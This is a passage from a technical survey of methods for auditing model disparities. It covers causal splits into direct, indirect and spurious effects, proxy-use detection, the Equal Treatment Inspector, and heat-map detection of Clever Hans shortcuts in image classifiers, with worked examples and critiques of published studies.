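spurious = E[Y(1, M(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(1, M(1)) | A = 0]

All the terms cancel except the two groups' actual average outcomes. The direct effect is the result of changing A for members of group 0 while holding their mediators fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when the mediators are allowed to respond. The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone had A = 1, and it can come only from how the groups differed to begin with.

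For the toy lender the split depends on both the formula and the graph.

| Formula | Relation of A and P | A's share of the gap (marginal scores) | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6P | A influences P | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.6P | Common cause only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.6P − 0.48A | A influences P | −0.48 | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.6P − 0.48A | Common cause only | −0.48 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

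In every row, A's share under Lundberg's method equals the direct effect, as it does for any formula that only adds up its inputs. With marginal scores, postcode's share includes both indirect and spurious effects, so the scores can't be used to tell the two apart.

If the inputs interact, the split also depends on which change comes first. Suppose A influences P and the lender's formula is S = 0.6 × A × P, so that a good postcode helps only members of group 1. The gap is 0.54. If we change A first, keeping postcodes as they are in group 0, the direct effect is 0.06 and the indirect effect is 0.48. If we change the postcodes first, the indirect effect is 0, because postcode doesn't affect scores in group 0, and the direct effect is 0.54. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two splits, which gives a direct effect of 0.30 and an indirect effect of 0.24. The Shapley value also averages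 over the possible orders of the inputs.

An average can also hide direct effects that run in opposite directions. In one example, a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than an equally qualified young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an equally qualified older woman. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect averages to zero even though the company uses gender in every decision. Computing the effect separately for each age group reveals both effects.

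Plečko and Bareinboim also applied the split to the pay of US government employees in 2018 census data, where men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980 and an indirect effect of $5,126 through family status, education and work. The spurious effect is printed as −$1,675, but its sign is doubtful. Adding it gives a total of $13,431, which is close to the gap, while subtracting it, as their formula requires, gives $16,781. The direct effect includes every influence of gender that does not pass through a recorded mediator, such as an employer's prejudice or a difference in job duties that the census did not ask about.

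### What the split assumes

Nobody ever observes Y(1, M(0)), so an analyst has to estimate it from people who do exist. If the assumptions below hold, the three effects equal

direct = Σ [E(Y | 1, m, c) − E(Y | 0, m, c)] × P(m | 0, c) × P(c | 0)

indirect = Σ E(Y | 1, m, c) × [P(m | 1, c) − P(m | 0, c)] × P(c | 0)

spurious = Σ E(Y | 1, m, c) × P(m | 1, c) × [P(c | 1) − P(c | 0)]

where 0 and 1 are values of A and the sums run over all values of the mediators and confounders. The three formulas add up to the observed gap for any data set, even if the graph is wrong. A total that matches the gap is therefore no evidence that the split is correct.

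An analyst can separate the spurious part from the rest only if the recorded confounders account for every common cause of A and the mediators, and of A and the outcome. Separating the direct effect from the indirect one also requires that no unrecorded factor influences both the mediators and the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim show that such a factor can make the indirect effect impossible to compute even when the total effect can be computed. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, adds that A must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even a recorded one. An analyst can often satisfy this condition by treating such a variable as another mediator. There must also be people from both groups with each combination of characteristics that the formulas compare.

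The requirement that mediators and outcome share no hidden common cause is much easier to meet for a model than for a human decision-maker. A model's output depends only on its inputs, so if the analyst has all of them, nothing hidden can affect the output directly. A loan officer may be influenced by things that never reach the file. A bank that monitors its own model still has to justify the causal arrows it assumes among the inputs.

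Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, an Amazon software package from 2025, implements these formulas. The calculation takes about two seconds on 50,000 records, fast enough to repeat daily. Mahajan fitted a model to census income data and found that women were 20.3 percentage points less likely than men to receive a prediction above $50,000. The package attributed 16.5 points to a direct effect of gender and 3.9 to an indirect effect through education and occupation. Any influence of gender through an omitted variable, such as weekly hours, would count as direct, because a model without that variable can use gender in its place.

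The published results have no error bars, and the package does not handle hidden common causes. One result also conflicts with the others. For predicted law school grades, Mahajan reports a gap of 0.978 between white and Black students, with no confounders and a direct effect of 0.554. A separate test changes each person's race in a fitted causal model and recomputes the prediction, which barely changes (0.001). Mahajan takes this to mean that a model can be fair to individuals and unfair to groups. More likely, the two procedures measure different things, because without confounders the individual changes should average to the group gap.

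A gap in error rates is harder to split than a gap in average outcomes, because comparing only people with the same true outcome creates new dependencies among the causes of that outcome. The package therefore drops all mediators before splitting a gap in error rates. On the income data, the model without mediators predicted a low income for everyone, so there was no gap in error rates to split.

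### Following a single path

The indirect effect combines all routes through the mediators, but a bank may want to defend one of them and not another. A path-specific effect changes A along one chosen route and leaves it unchanged along the rest. Suppose the toy lender also used income I, which is high (I = 1) for 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 0:

S = 0.6 × P + 0.2 × I

The effect through income is the difference between S(0, P(0), I(1)) and S(0, P(0), I(0)), which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The effect through postcode is still 0.48. The bank could then argue that the 0.04 reflects ability to repay and try to remove the rest.

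This works as long as income does not influence where people live. If it does, part of the 0.48 runs from group to income to postcode to score, and the bank has to decide whether to count that part under income or postcode. Isolating the effect through postcode requires holding income as it would be in one group while postcodes respond as they would in the other. Income is then affected by A and affects both postcode and score. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that in this case the ordinary ("natural") direct and indirect effects through the later mediator (here, postcode) cannot be computed without further assumptions, even if the data include the earlier one (income).

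Interventional effects avoid this problem. The analyst gives each person a random postcode from the distribution for one group or the other, rather than asking what that particular person's postcode would have been. As *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains, natural effects start from individuals, whereas interventional effects start from subpopulations of people who share background characteristics. However, the direct and indirect parts may no longer add up to the ordinary total effect. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) points out that they add up to a different total, the effect of changing A and assigning the mediators at random.

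### Disparity that a cut-off adds

So far the gap has been in the score. The toy lender's cut-off of 0.5 turns a gap of 0.48 in scores into a gap of 0.80 in approval rates (90% against 10%). In a later paper, *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) distinguish between the disparity that a decision rule inherits from the world and the disparity that it adds. They define the margin complement as a person's decision (1 or 0) minus their score. The gap in decisions is therefore the gap in scores plus the gap in margin complements. Each of these two gaps also has a direct, an indirect and a spurious part.

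In the simplest example, a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model whose only input is gender predicts those probabilities. If the company then hires everyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women. Of the resulting 100-point gap, 2 points come from the old gap and 98 from the cut-off.

Plecko and Bareinboim prove that if the causal graph is right and the score is the best possible prediction, A has the same effect on the score as on the real outcome along each causal path. If the toy lender's scores are true probabilities of repayment, and A influences postcode, then 0.48 of the gap in approvals is inherited and 0.32 comes from the cut-off, all of it on the indirect path. A monitor that computed attributions for the score would not detect the 0.32. An inherited gap can still be unfair, as with the hospital algorithm that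 predicted medical spending.

Real scores are not perfect predictions, so one should also compare the effects on the score with those on the outcome. Plecko and Bareinboim did this for COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Florida used to predict reoffending. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the tool's prediction, but its direct effect on actual reoffending was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If their causal graph is right, the direct effect on the prediction cannot be inherited from one on reoffending. The cut-off also added markedly to the gap along every path, and a small minority of people accounted for the direct part.

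Different paths can also have opposite effects. In data from intensive care patients in Boston, Plecko and Bareinboim trained a model to select the half of patients at highest risk for closer monitoring. The direct effect of race made African-American patients less likely to be selected, and the cut-off increased that disadvantage. The indirect and spurious effects made them more likely to be selected. A hospital that checked only the overall gap would have seen only the net effect.

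### The New York mortgage study

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applied a causal split to 89,465 applications for home loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants, a gap of 7.5 points. On a subsample of 30,000 applications, Rajamanickam estimated a total effect of 7.9 points. Of these, 1.9 were direct (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6), and 6.1 ran through debt relative to income, loan size relative to property value, income and credit score. SHAP assigned race 0.8 points in a separate model trained to predict denials. The paper concludes that at least 1.9 points are direct discrimination and that SHAP understates it, but neither conclusion is well supported.

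Rajamanickam had to impute credit scores, using interest rates for approved loans and the lenders' stated reasons for denied ones. The paper treats the resulting errors as ordinary measurement noise that probably makes the indirect effect look too small. But the imputed score depends on the decision it is meant to help explain, so the errors need not behave like noise. If a lender charged Black borrowers higher rates than white borrowers with the same credit history, the Black borrowers would get lower imputed scores, and the discrimination would be counted as an indirect effect.

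The proof has a more basic problem. The study estimates interventional effects, giving each applicant finances drawn at random from those of white applicants with similar background characteristics W. It allows hidden common causes of finances and denial, such as inherited wealth, and assumes only that race is unrelated to other influences on finances and denial once W is known. From this it correctly derives

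E[Y(a, m) | W] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, W]

It then equates the right-hand side with E[Y | A = a, M = m, W], the denial rate among applicants who actually had finances m. This step is valid only if those applicants don't differ from others in any hidden way that affects denial. The condition fails if inherited wealth improves finances and also helps people get loans.

Suppose, for example, that half of each group has inherited wealth, and lenders deny 10% of those who have it and 30% of those who do not, regardless of race or finances. Among white applicants, 80% of those with inherited wealth and 40% of those without it have strong finances. Among Black applicants, the shares are 60% and 20%. All the study's assumptions hold, both groups have a denial rate of 20%, and race has no effect on denial by any path. Yet among applicants with strong finances, the denial rate is 16.7% for white applicants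 and 15% for Black applicants, because the Black applicants in this category are more likely to have inherited wealth. Among those with weak finances, the rates are 25% and 23.3% for the same reason. The study's formulas therefore yield a direct effect of −1.7 points and an indirect effect of 1.7 points, although both effects are zero.

The mediation literature includes the missing condition. *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding* (2026) assumes, for the same kind of effect, that Y(a, m) is independent of M given A and the background variables. It drops only a further condition that links outcomes and mediators under different values of A. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* likewise assumes no unobserved confounding between mediator and outcome. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*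 uses essentially the same estimation formula as the mortgage study and states the condition explicitly. Interventional effects help when A affects a common cause of the mediator and outcome, but the basic method needs that cause to be in the data. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) notes that the effects remain interpretable when such a cause is unmeasured, but computing them takes further assumptions.

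The claim that 1.9 points is a lower bound also fails. Rajamanickam argues that the natural direct effect is at least as large as the interventional one if weaker finances never reduce anyone's chance of denial. The proof treats the finances an applicant would have had if white as systematically different from the random draw, but under the study's assumptions the two have the same distribution. Suppose some applicants would have strong finances if they were white, and lenders would deny them only if they were Black and had weak finances. If lenders never deny anyone else, the natural direct effect is zero. The random draw gives some of these applicants weak finances, so the interventional effect is positive and exceeds the natural direct effect.

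Hidden wealth, as in the example, would make the direct estimate too low, while a financial difference missing from the records would count as direct and could make it too high. Rajamanickam calculates that a hidden factor would have to be associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68 to explain away the 1.9 points, and concedes that this is modest. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.1 would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to zero. The estimate also depends on the choice of graph. The study treats neighbourhood as a background characteristic, and Rajamanickam acknowledges that treating it as a consequence of race would lower the direct effect and raise the indirect one. Even without a causal interpretation, it is useful to know that recorded differences in finances go along with most of the gap.

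The SHAP figure of 0.8 lies inside the interval from 0.1 to 3.6, so the study does not show that the two methods disagree. The SHAP figure has no interval of its own and comes from a different kind of model. Rajamanickam also does not say how the individual scores were combined into a single number. For a constant effect of 1.9 points, Lundberg's difference between group averages would be 1.9, while the average absolute score, a common summary of importance, would be about 0.26 because only 7.5% of the applicants were Black. The paper's explanation is that SHAP credits the indirect effect to the financial variables. This is true and explains why SHAP would not assign the 6.1 points to race, but it does not explain why the direct effect would come out too small.

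## Detecting stand-ins for a protected attribute

Dividing a gap among inputs works well when the stand-in is a single input, as postcode is for the toy lender. But a model can build a stand-in from several inputs that individually reveal little about group membership. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore look for stand-ins among the steps of the model's calculation. A later method, the Equal Treatment Inspector, looks for them in the model's attribution scores.

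### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues define proxy use of a protected attribute as a model having a component, meaning any intermediate calculation, that is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the output. Both conditions are necessary. The toy lender's files contain A, which is perfectly associated with group membership, but the lender makes no proxy use of A because its formula ignores it. A record of missed payments would influence almost any lending model, but using it would not be proxy use if it had nothing to do with group membership.

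Both conditions must hold for the same component. Suppose a retailer shows an advert to customers who bought one product typical of pregnancy, such as scent-free lotion, and one typical of its absence, such as camping gear. A customer's full purchase history predicts pregnancy and determines who sees the advert, but this is not proxy use because the combination the retailer checks is unrelated to pregnancy. Now suppose the retailer picks out customers whose purchases do indicate pregnancy and advertises baby products to them. To hide this, it also shows the adverts to other customers who rarely look at them, so that being shown one is no longer associated with pregnancy. This is proxy use, but an auditor who only compared outcomes could not distinguish it from the first case.

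For a component with result X, the two measures are

association = 1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A)

influence = Pr(the output changes when X is replaced by a random person's X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know A. The association is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. It has to run in both directions because we can predict almost any attribute from the whole file if there are enough inputs, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model.

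For the toy lender with its cut-off of 0.5, postcode has an association of only 1 − (0.47 + 0.47)/1.47 = 0.36, even though it matches group membership for 90% of applicants. A low association score can therefore still indicate a close match. Postcode's influence is 0.5, because a random postcode differs from the applicant's own half the time and reverses the decision whenever it does. The auditor chooses a minimum for each measure.

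### Searching through the components

The search computes both measures for every component and reports the components that reach both minimums. A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its components include those questions and the branches below them. In a linear model, any subset of the terms can form a component, so the number of components grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The search can miss a stand-in made of many weak parts, and the 2017 version was impractical for deep neural networks.

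Datta and colleagues tried it on a decision tree that predicted income from about 48,000 census records without marital status. The search found a strong proxy involving relationship status, a finer-grained version of marital status. When they removed that input and retrained the tree, a new proxy appeared that combined an age of 31 or younger, one particular sex, and capital losses of at most 1,882.50. Deleting all three inputs could have hurt the model's performance, so they replaced the part of the tree containing the proxy with a constant, which left most of the tree unchanged.

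A proxy found this way may still be acceptable. In a model that predicted which students' grades would suffer, low study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but study time is clearly relevant to grades. In a model for targeting credit card adverts, a branch on the number of children was a proxy for health, and Datta and colleagues thought this might be inappropriate. Their definition leaves such decisions to a person or committee, which they call a "normative judgment oracle".

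The result of the search also depends on how someone has written the model. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four natural conditions:

- Using the attribute directly counts as proxy use.
- Replacing the attribute with an exact calculation of it still counts.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

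An example with two fair coins shows the conflict. Let the protected attribute be whether the coins match. One program works out whether they match, combines this with the first coin to infer the second, and outputs the second. This program uses the attribute under the first two conditions. Another program reads the second coin and outputs it. The two programs always give the same output, but the second coin alone contains no information about whether the coins match, so the second program has no proxy use under the last condition. A search of the code can distinguish the programs, but a developer might therefore hide a proxy by rewriting the code. Datta and colleagues assume that the developer is not trying to evade detection.

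### Why the attribute's own score is not enough

Anyone who can run a model can compute its marginal attribution scores, even without seeing its code, but the protected attribute's own score is not enough to detect proxies. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that this score is enough to determine whether the model's output is independent of the attribute in one narrow case, when the model is linear, the attribute is among its inputs, and all the inputs are independent of one another. Each input's score is then its weight times its distance from its average. If the protected attribute's score is zero for everyone, its weight must be zero, because people differ on the attribute. The output then depends only on inputs that are independent of the attribute, so it is independent of the attribute too. But such inputs cannot be proxies for the attribute, so the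 result covers only cases in which there is no proxy to find.

Without independence, the result fails. Let X take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the protected attribute be X², which is 1 or 4. The model is

S = β₀ + β₁X

where β₀ and β₁ are constants. It ignores the square, so the square's marginal score is zero. The conditional score is also zero, because knowing the square leaves the sign of X open and the expected output stays at β₀. However, the output is β₀ ± β₁ in one group and β₀ ± 2β₁ in the other. Both groups average β₀, so Lundberg's comparison of group averages would not find anything either. If β₁ is positive and the cut-off is β₀ + 1.5β₁, the model approves half of one group and nobody in the other.

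### The Equal Treatment Inspector

Mougan and colleagues therefore examine all the scores together. They split the data into three parts and use the first to train the model, if it is not already trained. For each person in the second part, they compute the Shapley value of every input except the protected attribute. They then train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict the person's group from those values. They test the inspector on the third part.

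The inspector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of group 1 above a random member of group 0, with ties counting as half. If the scores contain no information about group, every inspector has a true AUC of 0.5, so an AUC significantly above 0.5 is evidence that the scores differ between groups. For the toy lender, postcode's score is 0.30 or −0.30. An inspector that uses this score ranks 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs correctly and ties on another 18%, so its AUC is 0.90.

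Mougan and colleagues define equal treatment as requiring the scores to be independent of group. This implies strict demographic parity, meaning that predictions have the same distribution in both groups. If the whole list of scores has the same distribution in both groups, so does its sum, which is the prediction minus the overall average prediction.

A model's output can differ between groups even when each score, taken separately, has the same distribution in both. With the same two coins, each worth 0 or 1, a model could output the first minus the second. If group 1 contains the cases where the coins match, each coin's score has the same distribution in both groups, but the output is always 0 in group 1 and either 1 or −1 in group 0.

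Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment, because the contributions of different inputs can cancel. Suppose a model adds two inputs. In one group the first input averages −2 and the second averages 2, and in the other group these averages are swapped. The model's outputs have the same distribution in both groups, but either input's score alone is nearly enough to identify the group.

The proof requires every input's score, but the inspector leaves out the score for the protected attribute. If the lender's formula were 0.06 + 0.48 × A, postcode's score would be zero for everyone, and the inspector's AUC would be 0.5 despite a gap of 0.48. The guarantee therefore applies only to models that do not take the protected attribute as an input. Mougan Navarro (2025) makes this assumption explicitly in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*,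 a thesis that extends the work.

An AUC of 0.5 can also mean that the inspector is too simple. Mougan and colleagues mostly used logistic regression, which ranks people by a weighted sum of their scores. In the example with X², logistic regression would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, because positive and negative values of X are equally common in both groups. A decision tree could separate the groups perfectly. The AUC also depended on the inspector in real data, ranging from 0.634 with a single decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression for one model of census incomes.

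### Synthetic and census experiments

Mougan and colleagues first tested the inspector on synthetic data with 10,000 cases and three inputs, of which only the third was correlated with group. When the outcome depended on all three inputs, the inspector's AUC rose steadily with that correlation. When the outcome depended only on the first two, the AUC stayed near 0.5, as it should. A classifier that predicted group from the raw inputs raised a false alarm in the second setting, because it did not account for how little the model used the third input.

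They then trained models on US census data and compared pairs of racial groups. With randomly assigned groups, the inspector's AUC for the income model was 0.501 (95% interval 0.494 to 0.507). With real groups, the AUC was always well above 0.5, and education was a major reason for the difference. The table compares the inspector with a classifier that was given only the model's predictions, using averages over 100 random samples.

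| Model predicts | Groups compared | AUC from attribution scores | AUC from predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Income | Black and Mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

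In the last three rows, the attribution scores reveal a good deal about race even though the predictions reveal almost nothing. Mougan and colleagues describe such cases as discrimination that demographic parity fails to identify. That claim is too strong, partly because AUC measures how well the scores separate the groups, not how much they affect the predictions. If the toy lender's formula were 0.006 × P, the gap would shrink from 0.48 to 0.0048, but the AUC would still be 0.90. The high values in the table could therefore come from large contributions that cancel or from small ones that hardly affect the predictions. Datta and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring a minimum influence.

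The disputed choice between marginal and conditional scores made little difference here. When Mougan and colleagues compared the two on linear models, the AUCs were the same to at least five decimal places.

### When groups differ in a legitimate input

A more serious objection is that the inspector also flags models that rely on legitimate differences. Suppose a lender uses only income, which is high for 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. The inspector ranks 35% of pairs correctly and ties on 50%, so its AUC is 0.60, about the same as for the Black and Mixed groups in the income model. Yet the lender gives applicants with the same income the same score. In a linear model, each marginal score is a shifted and rescaled input, so the inspector tests whether the model's inputs have the same joint distribution in both groups, which would be true of few real populations.

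The same problem affects Mougan and colleagues' example, the blind review of papers from Germany and the United Kingdom. They argue that equal treatment ensures that reviewers judge papers solely on quality. But if one country's papers were better on average, reviewers who considered only quality would fail the test.

Mougan and colleagues leave the choice between principles of fairness to public debate. Mougan Navarro comes closest to a reply, arguing that hiring someone for better grades is fair unless those grades depend on ethnicity. On this view, the inspector correctly flags the income-only lender. The view is coherent, but it implies that every input that depends on group membership is suspect, even engine size in motor insurance.

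Antonio Ferrara, who co-wrote the inspector paper, takes the problem more seriously in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Ferrara points out that demographic parity can flag a model merely because gender is correlated with a legitimate input such as education. The thesis includes a separate test for rankings, CONDOR, which checks whether a ranking still depends on the protected attribute after adjusting for task-relevant inputs. But Ferrara also writes that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently", which is not true of the income-only lender in any ordinary sense.

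An auditor could make a similar adjustment to the inspector by comparing only applicants with the same income. The income-only lender would then have an AUC of 0.5, because the applicants in each comparison would have the same score. For the lender that used 0.6 × P + 0.2 × I, postcode would still reveal group membership, and the AUC would be 0.90 if income and postcode are unrelated within each group. The auditor would first have to decide that income is a legitimate reason for the groups to differ, much as Datta and colleagues' oracle decided that study time was.

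## Finding shortcuts in image models

In lending data, income has its own column, so an auditor can judge whether it is a legitimate reason for a decision. An image model's inputs are pixels, and a single pixel means very little. Auditors of image models therefore often start with a heat map, which shows the attribution score of each pixel or region, with high scores in bright colours.

### Making a heat map

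The simplest heat map uses gradients. Let F(x) be the model's score for a class, such as "horse", given an image x. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which F changes as that pixel gets brighter, and the map shows its size:

score of pixel i = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose X-rays from one hospital carry a tag of brightness t, between 0 and 1, and a model's score is F = min(2t, 1). At t = 1 the whole score comes from the tag, but the gradient is zero because dimming the tag slightly changes nothing. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradients while the image fades in from a baseline x′, usually a black image:

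score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the tag, the gradient is 2 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second, so the score is 1 × (2 × ½) = 1, the model's full output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). The baseline plays the same role as reference data for Shapley values, and the choice of baseline also affects the scores. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so the map cannot highlight a black marker even if the model relies on it heavily.

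Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and gives each feature map Aₖ a weight wₖ, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over that grid. It then computes

heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, and images 224 pixels wide, the grid has only 7 × 7 cells. The map therefore shows a general area, not an outline.

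Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's output score back through the network to the pixels, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. The pixels' shares add up to the output score.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a model by applying layer-wise relevance propagation to two classifiers trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers recognised horses well. For one, a deep neural network, the resulting heat map highlighted the horse and rider. For the other, an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier,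 it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These counterfactual edits are stronger evidence of the shortcut than the heat map, which mainly showed where to edit.

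A single heat map can expose a shortcut, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that inspecting individual maps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Checking thousands of maps by hand would take too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis. This procedure computes a heat map for every image in a class and builds a graph in which each map is a point and similar maps have strong links. It then looks for groups that are strongly linked internally but weakly linked to each other. If the graph has k nearly separate groups, a matrix describing the links has k eigenvalues close to zero, and the next eigenvalue is noticeably larger. An analyst can therefore count the small eigenvalues to find the likely number of groups, then look at a few maps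 from each.

The horse photographs fell into four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. They highlighted the source tag in the remaining two, one made up of portrait photographs and the other of landscape photographs.

The procedure also found a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

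*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the procedure with a score for how cleanly the groups in each class separate, so an analyst knows which classes to inspect first. A high score can reflect acceptable strategies, since a model might reasonably recognise some ships by their sails and others by the bow. So someone still has to look at the groups and decide, for instance, whether hurdles are an acceptable sign of a horse. A cue spread thinly over every image may also not form a group.

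### When nobody knows the cue

The horse tag was easy to recognise as a fault once someone saw it highlighted. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help a person find such a fault without knowing what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

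A model counted as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class, and as clean if each of the three cues moved less than 10%. Adebayo and colleagues then scored the visual similarity between heat maps, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of these scores over the three tasks for plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

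| What the test compares | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue: the faulty model's map for an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue | 0.47–0.79 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Unknown cue: the faulty and clean models' maps for an image without the cue | 0.32–0.42 | 0.22–0.38 |
| False alarm: the faulty and clean models' maps for an image with the cue | 0.45–0.68 | 0.33–0.56 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but they largely missed the blur. More worryingly, they also highlighted the tag for clean models, which did not use it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of faulty models had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map that highlights only the tag, while those of clean models had a similarity of 0.76. A bright tag on a gradient map was therefore no evidence that the model relied on the tag.

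The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a fault when the image lacks the cue. Yet a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 is weak by their own scale, so the faulty and clean models' maps differed considerably. Maps from two clean models might differ just as much, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the fault affected the maps.

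They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heat maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or concept activation scores. An analyst computes a concept activation score by collecting examples of a concept, such as photographs with a tag, and finding the direction inside the network that separates them from other images. The score measures how the prediction responds to a change along that direction.

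| Median rating of faulty models | Not told about possible cues | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made the uninformed participants more cautious, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and they did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any method. Among the informed participants, only those using concept activation conclusively rejected them. That method can test only concepts that somebody has supplied, so it is little help in finding a cue that nobody has thought of. Differences of one point also deserve some caution, because informed participants who saw only predictions wrongly rated faulty models above clean ones, with medians of 4 and 3.

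In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain evidence of a fault even if people cannot see it. They first showed that Adebayo and colleagues' three similarity measures reveal little on their own, since all three were above 0.96 even when they replaced the heat maps with pure noise.

Cardozo and colleagues instead proposed measuring how well a trained classifier can tell from one explanation whether the model is faulty. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on simple synthetic shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the rest. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and noise gave 0.51. With integrated gradients, the accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. On the second set, accuracy stayed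 above 0.98 even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing wrong.

This is good evidence that the information exists, at least for simple images. However, the classifier learned from models that the researchers had deliberately made faulty with the same cue. Its builders therefore knew the cue, while people looking at a heat map did not. An auditor who had only one model and did not suspect a particular cue could not train such a classifier, so the result does not contradict the finding about human users.

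### When the cue is missing from the image

A shortcut can also cause errors when its cue is absent, and an ordinary heat map can't highlight a cue that isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so a reviewer might have concluded that the network had used the right part of the image and made an ordinary mistake.

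Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training images. For each training image, they computed how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the error on that image. They did the same for the misclassified sheep and measured how closely the two changes pointed in the same direction. The closest matches were training images of sheep with the red square. They then computed how sensitive the match was to each pixel of those training images, and the resulting map highlighted the square. As they put the square on a larger share of the images, accuracy on sheep fell and the square's score rose.

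The method requires access to the training images and the network's parameters. For an auditor who has both, it addresses the situation where Adebayo and colleagues found heat maps least useful, because the image being examined doesn't have to contain the cue.

### Hiding part of the image

An auditor who has only the model's outputs can hide part of an image and see whether the prediction changes, much as cutting out the horse tag did. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automated this for any concept that a user can name and that occupies a definite place in the picture. A separate model that matches text with images finds the 50 images that best fit a phrase such as "a person smiling". It then identifies the parts of each image that fit the phrase, about 7% of the area, and the method covers them by blurring them or filling them with a colour or noise. The concept's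 score for an image is

M(original image) − M(image with the concept hidden)

where M is the audited model's probability for the class. The overall score is the average over the images, divided by its standard deviation to penalise erratic results.

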